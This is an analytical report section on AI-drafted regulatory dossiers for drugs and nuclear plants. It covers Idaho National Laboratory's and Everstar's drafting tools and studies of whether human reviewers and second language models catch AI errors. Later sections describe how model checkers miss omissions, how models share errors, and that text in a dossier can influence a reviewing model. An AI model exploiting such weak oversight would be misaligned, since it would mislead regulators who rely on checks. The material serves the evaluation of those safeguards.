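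Drafting is the riskiest of the three because an assessor can end up reading the summary instead of the source and copying its errors into the assessment report. The MHRA, the British regulator, says it now has £1 million to pilot AI help with scientific advice, trial assessments and licensing decisions, and that people will still make the final decisions. If those tools summarize evidence, the MHRA will face the problem it avoided in 2024 by ruling out generative approaches.

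The checking tool's accuracy is the easiest to measure, since a factory either has the certificate or doesn't. Even so, a small spot check could miss rare errors. If one in 200 of the tool's passes were wrong, assessors who rechecked 100 passes would have a 61% chance of finding no errors. They would need to recheck about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The MHRA could avoid most of that work by running the tool on old applications that its assessors have already checked by hand.

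## AI-drafted licence documents for nuclear plants

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must submit a dossier showing that the plant is safe at its proposed site. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy (DOE) can authorize test reactors. The central document, the safety analysis, describes the plant, examines what could go wrong and explains what would keep radiation away from people. The NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing the application for NuScale's small reactor and evaluated about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026).

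### The Idaho laboratory's drafting tool

In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that the laboratory would use a Microsoft tool to generate safety analysis reports that the NRC and DOE require. According to the announcement (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025), the tool only assembles text from engineering and safety documents for people to verify and "does not perform analyses" on the documents. Engineers still have to calculate, for example, how hot the fuel would get if a pump failed.

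Sinha Roy and colleagues at the laboratory have published a plan for testing the tool. Their test case is DOME, a facility for experimental reactors that the laboratory is building inside the containment structure of an old reactor. Engineers had already written DOME's preliminary safety analysis and DOE had approved it, so the team can compare an AI-written version with the approved one section by section.

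At first, staff will upload the design documents and calculation reports, then prompt the tool for each section and tell it which source to use. Later, the tool will draw on a database of how parts of the plant relate to each other, and finally on the project's live design data. At that stage, if an engineer changes a pipe diameter, the new value should appear in the text, which would reduce the risk of quoting a superseded draft.

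The evaluation team will check the output for false statements, gaps, wrong units and differences between repeated runs. Nuclear safety analysts who did not work on the original will score it against a checklist. In the last test, DOE staff will carry out a mock review using the criteria for real submissions, and the team will call the case study a success if the document passes.

This test is more demanding than Takeda's, which had a single grader. But the team will choose the sources for each section by looking at the approved document and asking the people who wrote it. A company drafting its first safety analysis has no such list of sources, so the test won't show whether the tool can identify which calculations belong in the report. Passing the mock review also wouldn't prove that nothing was missing, because the reviewers might overlook the same gap.

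The laboratory appears to have published no results. Its plan gives a potential saving of "as much as 50%" in both drafting and review time but no measurement to support it. DOE later attributed the figure to "a recent study". In *AI For Permitting*, Lacich presented the NRC with Microsoft's own estimate of a 25 to 75% saving in the cost of compiling permit documents, also without a trial to support it. The same slides include a plan to quantify the tool's error rates.

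### One chapter in one day

DOE has reported one completed trial of a different tool, Gordian, made by the company Everstar. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for DOE's own approval process, into text for an NRC licence application. It generated 208 pages in one day, which the Department of Energy (2026) says would typically take a team of people four to six weeks. The result was only chapter 5 of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes it as a licence application.

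Gordian worked from federal regulations, the NRC's document database and three safety documents written by human experts. Experts also wrote detailed instructions for each step, which required the model to cite a source for what it wrote and to check its own work.

An expert who reviewed the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first version). DOE has not published the number of errors or the time the expert spent. As with AutoIND, the time-saving figure covers only the drafting. Here it also seems to leave out the time spent writing the instructions, although a company could reuse those.

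A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a safety limit from an operating range, a weakness the department's announcement leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor normally runs with its coolant at 700 to 750°C and that the safety analysis allows at most 800°C. If the draft gives 800°C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the plant with no margin left. A program that only checks whether cited figures appear in the source would miss the error, because 800°C does appear there.

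The spokesperson also said the chapter was incomplete because the preliminary documents behind it were. That is a fair explanation, and DOE reports that Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information. AutoIND did not mark the gaps in its drafts, so a tool that does would be an improvement. To measure how well Gordian finds gaps, DOE would need to compare its list with one that experts compiled independently. DOE plans a scoring rubric and a second AI agent that checks drafts against NRC guidance.

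This kind of conversion may soon become more common. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support commercial applications with data from DOE and military demonstration reactors. Applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Those differences are easy to miss in a conversion. If the demonstration reactor was in a desert and the commercial one will be beside a river, the old safety analysis may contain nothing about floods. An AI could convert that analysis accurately, with every reference correct, and still leave out flooding, which could be the main hazard at the new site.

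### The regulator's own AI and the 18-month deadline

The NRC has been more cautious with AI than the FDA. In August 2025 it launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using NRC documents. In March 2026 the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said most of its AI uses were still pilots and that it was testing models on public data, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

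In slides on its 2026 activities, the NRC lists AI for licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. It also wants to use generative AI for requests to raise a plant's power or renew its licence, and for reactors that repeat an earlier design.

By June, Sall was saying that AI had cut months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC appears to have published no data separating the effect of AI from that of its other reforms. The MHRA's figures for clinical trials have the same problem.

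A 2024 law required the NRC to speed up its reviews, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. It is rewriting its rules to meet that target and expects the work to continue well into 2027, according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). Senators heard in May 2026 that the agency also expects to handle more licensing work with fewer staff, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC’s Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

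The agency has also told its independent committee of reactor experts to concentrate on "novel and noteworthy issues", according to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. This makes sense if familiar sections are usually right, but fewer people would now see a wrong number in those sections, which are also the ones applicants are most likely to draft with an LLM.

Faster drafting doesn't shorten the NRC's review by itself, because the 18 months cover only the agency's work. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory therefore want to speed up the exchange of questions and answers during the review. They propose that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator settle routine questions. In an example from *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), the applicant's agent discloses that formal test reports are unfinished. After two unsuccessful requests, the regulator's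 agent drafts a formal request, which an NRC reviewer must approve before it goes out.

That protects the applicant from a mistaken formal request. It offers less protection against an agent that accepts a bad answer, because there is then no formal request to prompt the reviewer to look at the answer.

Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports that 95% of the interactions in an analysis of more than 1,200 licensing documents raised no blocking issue. This suggests there is plenty of routine correspondence to automate, but people learned that those questions were harmless by dealing with them, and an agent would have to recognize the other 5% in advance. Dave puts the savings at 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. Another slide compares 15 months and $28 million with seven years and $500 million, which would be cuts of 82% in time and 94% in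 cost. The slides don't explain why the two sets of savings differ or name a licence application that has gone through the AI-assisted process.

### Whether writing the document is itself a check

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the policy research group AI Now Institute, makes the fullest case against AI drafting. It argues that promoters of AI drafting misunderstand what licensing documents are for. The people responsible for a plant have to understand and control its risks, and they gain much of that understanding while working out and writing down why the plant is safe. British nuclear regulation explicitly requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

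Suppose a plant's design description says that its two emergency cooling pumps are independent. An engineer who has to explain why one fault cannot stop both might trace their power cables and discover that the cables run through the same cabinet. An LLM working from the design description could write that the pumps are independent and cite the right page. A reviewer who checked the citation would find that it supported the sentence. The LLM would have introduced no error, but the shared cabinet would go unnoticed.

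Guerra and Khlaaf add that reviewers tend to trust AI output too readily, which experiments on overreliance have examined directly. They also expect careful checking to take longer than writing without AI. They cite a study in which early-2025 tools slowed programmers down by 19%, but this is weak evidence about licensing work with the tools of late 2026. Their comparison of LLM accuracy with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems is also weak, because the models scored below 50% on short factual questions, whereas drafting tools work from supplied documents, and because the reliability of a safety system is a different quantity from the accuracy of a text.

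Their argument is stronger when they cite a literature review by two NASA researchers. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for using LLMs for safety arguments. They found no study that compared the costs of different ways of producing or assessing such arguments, or measured how automation affects the people supervising it. Improving the models would not settle how automation affects supervisors. Graydon and Lehman warn that automation changes the human's job and could "set the human up to fail".

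Supporters reply that much licensing text is repetitive. A dossier describes the same site and systems many times, and converting DOE's format into the NRC's mostly restates analysis that engineers have already done. DOE wants experts to spend their time refining and reviewing drafts instead. The applicant remains responsible for the submission. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating" what its own AI produces.

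The reply is convincing for site descriptions and changes of format, but less so for the argument about the pumps. The boundary between the two is unclear even at the Idaho laboratory. Sinha Roy and colleagues include "accident analyses" among the repetitive tasks that AI can automate, although the laboratory had said that the tool performs no analyses. They may mean only writing up finished calculations, but an engineer doing that can notice that an assumption is wrong.

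Bloomfield (2025), a specialist in safety cases, distinguishes two possibilities in the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*: people may produce good safety cases because they struggle with them, or despite the struggle. An AI that removes the effort would also remove some of the checking in the first case, but would only save wasted work in the second. Both probably happen within one dossier. Engineers under deadline pressure also copy old text, and anyone who copied "independent" from the design description would have missed the cabinet. An AI tool with access to the electrical drawings might have found it.

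Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger. Researchers could have some engineers write a hazard analysis and others review an AI draft of the same analysis, then question both groups about the plant and count the design faults each group found. Until someone does this, a cautious company could have engineers write the safety argument first and let the AI draft the descriptions around it.

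In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute asks the federal government to prohibit all use of generative AI in permitting. A complete ban would also rule out the lowest-risk uses, such as searching for inconsistencies between documents. Relying on AI could also gradually erode staff skills. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that this could affect regulators and researchers as well as plant operators.

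### How nuclear review differs from drug review

Reactor applications are rare, so it is hard to estimate how often AI drafting introduces errors. If one in 20 AI-drafted applications contained a dangerous mistake, a perfect check of the first ten would still have about a 60% chance of finding none. Experience after approval is also a poor guide. A drug's side effect may become apparent within a few years as thousands of patients take it, but a mistake in the analysis of a rare reactor accident can stay hidden unless the accident happens.

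An FDA reviewer can reanalyse data from individual rats or patients, but a nuclear reviewer has no equivalent trial data. Much of the evidence about severe reactor accidents comes from calculations, because nobody can run large trials of reactor meltdowns. A reviewer can repeat a calculation, but if it wrongly assumes that two pumps fail independently, the repeat will underestimate the risk again.

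Applicants reuse earlier designs heavily, so software can compare a new application with an approved one and mark every changed line, which lets reviewers concentrate on the changes. But the comparison doesn't mark lines that should have changed and didn't, such as a flood level from the previous site. Reuse can also copy one mistake into every later plant. Under an October 2025 agreement, the NRC's reviews of reactors that DOE has already approved will focus on new risks, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, so an error in the original DOE analysis could get less attention in the NRC's review.

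Outsiders can see much more of a reactor application than of a drug dossier. The NRC holds public hearings and publishes many of the documents, except for proprietary and security-related material. In September 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced six bills on nuclear regulation, including provisions on mandatory hearings and independent technical review, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026). Reporters found the invented references in the Make America Healthy Again report within a week. They could check a published reactor application in the same way, but finding the shared cabinet would take an engineer with access to the electrical drawings.

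## Experiments on whether people and second models catch AI errors

Regulators and companies answer most worries about AI-written text by saying that a person checks it. The FDA says this about Elsa, the NRC about its own AI tools, and Weave about AutoIND. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail, for example because the reviewer has too much work or too little information. Human review then needs testing, like any other part of the system.

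Nobody appears to have published a test of whether regulators' own reviewers catch AI errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments with doctors and with scientists who review research papers.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

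Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. The physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

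The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group. The course may have helped, but the planted errors still had a large effect.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The suggestions did not come from an LLM, and users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often.

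In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimates. Wrong advice moved their estimates from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice fixed 29 errors. Time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

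The FDA's AI chief pointed to references as a reason to trust Elsa. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors use such references. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. The AI made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could revise their own.

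Some physicians first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source did. The numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is worrying for dossiers, because models often cite real sources for claims those sources do not support.

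### When AI help improves accuracy

The same dermatology physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. That help corrected 110 wrong answers but made 23 right ones wrong.

AI advice can improve people's accuracy even when they trust it too much. These physicians adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted incorrect advice in 65% of the cases where they had been right. If they always behaved this way, and the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs, then by a rough calculation its advice would raise their average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 43% of the time.

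Some other trials also found benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about patient care but they took more time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss cases with clinicians. The 70 clinicians scored 82 to 85% with it, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 87% according to the results section, or 90% according to the abstract. Its score was not significantly different from that of the clinicians who used it. If a model is more accurate than the person checking it, some of that person's corrections will be wrong.

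Overreliance also does less harm when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a specialized image model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). Pathologists became more accurate overall, and did worse after seeing the model's prediction in only 0.6% of observations.

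Checking a draft can also remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

A safety regulator cannot rely on average accuracy, though. A reviewer might use AI to correct ten minor mistakes and still overlook the two liver cases in the invented trial because the summary left them out. The reviewer's average accuracy would improve, but the approval decision could be worse.

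It is unclear how far the results for doctors apply to FDA toxicologists, who have more time than the 12 minutes per case in the Pakistani trial and can open the underlying reports, but also have far more to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias (overreliance) appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

### Experiments with people who review documents

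Peer reviewers of research papers do work closer to a regulator's. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. For a subset of papers and reviewers, the experiment randomly assigned either a ban on LLMs or a policy that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper.

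Decisions were almost the same whether the conference banned reviewers from using LLMs or permitted limited use, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5% under the two policies. Reviews written under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. This is mildly reassuring about limited use of LLMs, but the researchers planted no errors, so the result does not show whether reviewers missed more. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use it did not allow. An agency that tells its reviewers to verify every AI answer should therefore not assume that they all do.

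People also miss errors when they review without AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. Agency reviewers may well do better because they have access to more data and can question the applicant, but they may still miss errors.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a small trial in which people extracted data from papers on infectious diseases, a task much like part of a toxicologist's job. Their answers were all correct with and without an LLM. They worked about 23% faster with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small and the task too easy to show what happens when the LLM is wrong.

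### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reviewer can check a false sentence in a summary against the source, but if the summary leaves out the three rats with dying liver cells, nothing in it prompts a check. Reading the source would reveal the omission, but a reviewer who uses the summary to save time skips that reading.

People may be no worse at catching omissions than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of either kind. But these messages are short, and a missing item may be easier to spot in them than in a summary of a 300-page report. Even if people caught both kinds of error at the same rate, they would miss more omissions, because AI summaries tend to leave out more than they invent.

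### Loss of skill

A reviewer has to know what a study report should contain to notice that a finding is missing, and people may lose such skills if software does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* describes a 2025 study of 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors did all of these examinations without AI, some before the centres introduced it as a routine aid and some after. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

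That is a relative fall of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the absolute fall. The study was observational, and although its analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, other differences between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload, could have contributed. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause.

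The software in the study analyzed images and was not an LLM, and spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from judging a toxicity study over several days. The study gives agencies a reason to periodically test how well their reviewers work without AI, but its results can't be used to predict how much skill a toxicologist would lose.

### A second model as the checker

A company or agency could have a second LLM check the first one's work for errors that people miss. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes. In each pair, one note was correct and the other had a single error, either a missing fact or a false or altered statement. The checking model judged each note against the transcript of the consultation.

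The experiment tested eight versions of the check. With ties counted as half, the model scored the note with a false statement below its correct counterpart in 79 to 94% of pairs. For omissions, the range was 50 to 63%, where chance is 50%. Changing the wording or asking the model several times did not produce a usable detector.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions missed most omissions. They did worst when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when a diagnosis mentioned an examination result that the examination section had left out.

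These results probably understate what the best systems can do. In the main tests, Fox and colleagues did not let the checking model reason before answering, to match the cost limits of ordinary use. With a Gemini model, one version of the simple check flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and less than 4% of the correct ones.

A checking model can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from published sources and had an LLM check it. The LLM caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers to support wrong entries. A reviewer might trust a confirmation more if it cites a page number.

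A checking model did better in *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested it on published AI papers. The model found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people who examined 316 of its other warnings confirmed 83% of them. These results would make it a useful extra check but a poor substitute for a human one. Text in a dossier can also influence a model that reads it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

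A second check helps much only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

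Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

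Taking a vote among many models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote by 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it.

The effect of shared mistakes on a dossier is easy to calculate. Suppose one model drafts a summary and omits a share *a* of the important findings, and another model reviews it and would miss a share *b* of them. The share that both miss is

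P(both miss) = *ab* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the two models' misses. It is 0 if one model is no more or less likely to miss a finding when the other misses it, and 1 if both miss exactly the same findings.

Suppose each model misses 5% of findings, so *a* and *b* are both 0.05. If their misses are independent, both models miss the same finding 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, or 25 times in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the second part of the formula adds 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02375, for a total of about 2.6%, or 263 in 10,000.

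| Correlation between misses | Findings both models miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 73 |
| 0.31 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 263 |
| 1 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two models' errors nearly triples the number of findings that both miss, compared with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewing model misses more than half of the findings that the drafting model omitted, although it misses only 5% of findings overall.

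The 5% is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for dossiers. The 60% and 87% figures are based only on cases where both models were wrong, so they are not correlations of this kind.

The value of 0.31 comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which tested models on other kinds of documents. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the texts, found 56 of the errors in a fresh session, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.31. The correlation could be higher or lower between a model that drafts a toxicology summary and one that reviews it.

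### How the safeguards compare

The most direct way to protect people from wrong AI advice is to have them reach their own conclusion first. According to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces overreliance. But the dermatology physicians and pathology experts recorded their own answers first, and some still changed correct ones after seeing the AI's advice.

Everett and colleagues compared showing clinicians the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own, and found no significant difference in overall scores. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial had no planted errors and the AI was usually right, so following its advice tended to improve scores. The results are therefore weak evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

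Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's opinion shifted towards the clinician's when the prompt included the clinician's answer, even though they had told the AI to analyze the case independently first. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from Elsa would therefore do better to leave their own conclusion out of the prompt.

For omissions, the case for independent reading is stronger than these trials suggest. A toxicologist who lists the main findings of a study report before seeing the AI's summary can compare the two and notice what the summary left out. The same procedure improved the checking models. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes software that enforces this order and shows the two assessments side by side only after the reviewer has finished. Because the reviewer has to read the source, the agency loses much of the time it hoped to save, but it could limit the requirement to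 studies that determine the dose or a warning.

In a random audit, an expert reads the study reports behind a random sample of summaries and lists the important findings without having seen the AI's version. A colleague then compares each list with the summary. This is the best way to estimate how many errors remain in an agency's real work, because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated. However, it doesn't catch errors in summaries outside the sample.

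*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human reviews such an audit needs if an LLM also rates the documents. The better the LLM's ratings predict the human ones, the fewer human reviews are needed. The LLM could therefore save reviewers a lot of work in checking for false statements, but it would save them little in checking for omissions if it detects those hardly better than chance.

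An agency can test how well people or models catch AI errors by planting errors for them to find. It could put 40 errors into AI summaries of old dossiers, where they cannot affect a live decision, and count how many its reviewers find. If they found 30, their true detection rate would probably lie between 60 and 86%. This result would apply only to the kinds of error the agency planted. The experiments with doctors show that this method can expose serious weaknesses, but they do not show that regular tests make people more careful.

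Convincing omissions are hard to create because documents repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Removing a finding from a dossier would probably be harder, because the study report, the summary and the overview all report it.

Using different models for drafting and reviewing takes the least staff time, which helps an agency as short-staffed as the FDA, but the evidence for it is limited. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

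A company can draft with one model and check with another. An agency that wants to use a different model from the applicant's needs to know which one the applicant used, and applicants do not have to disclose it.
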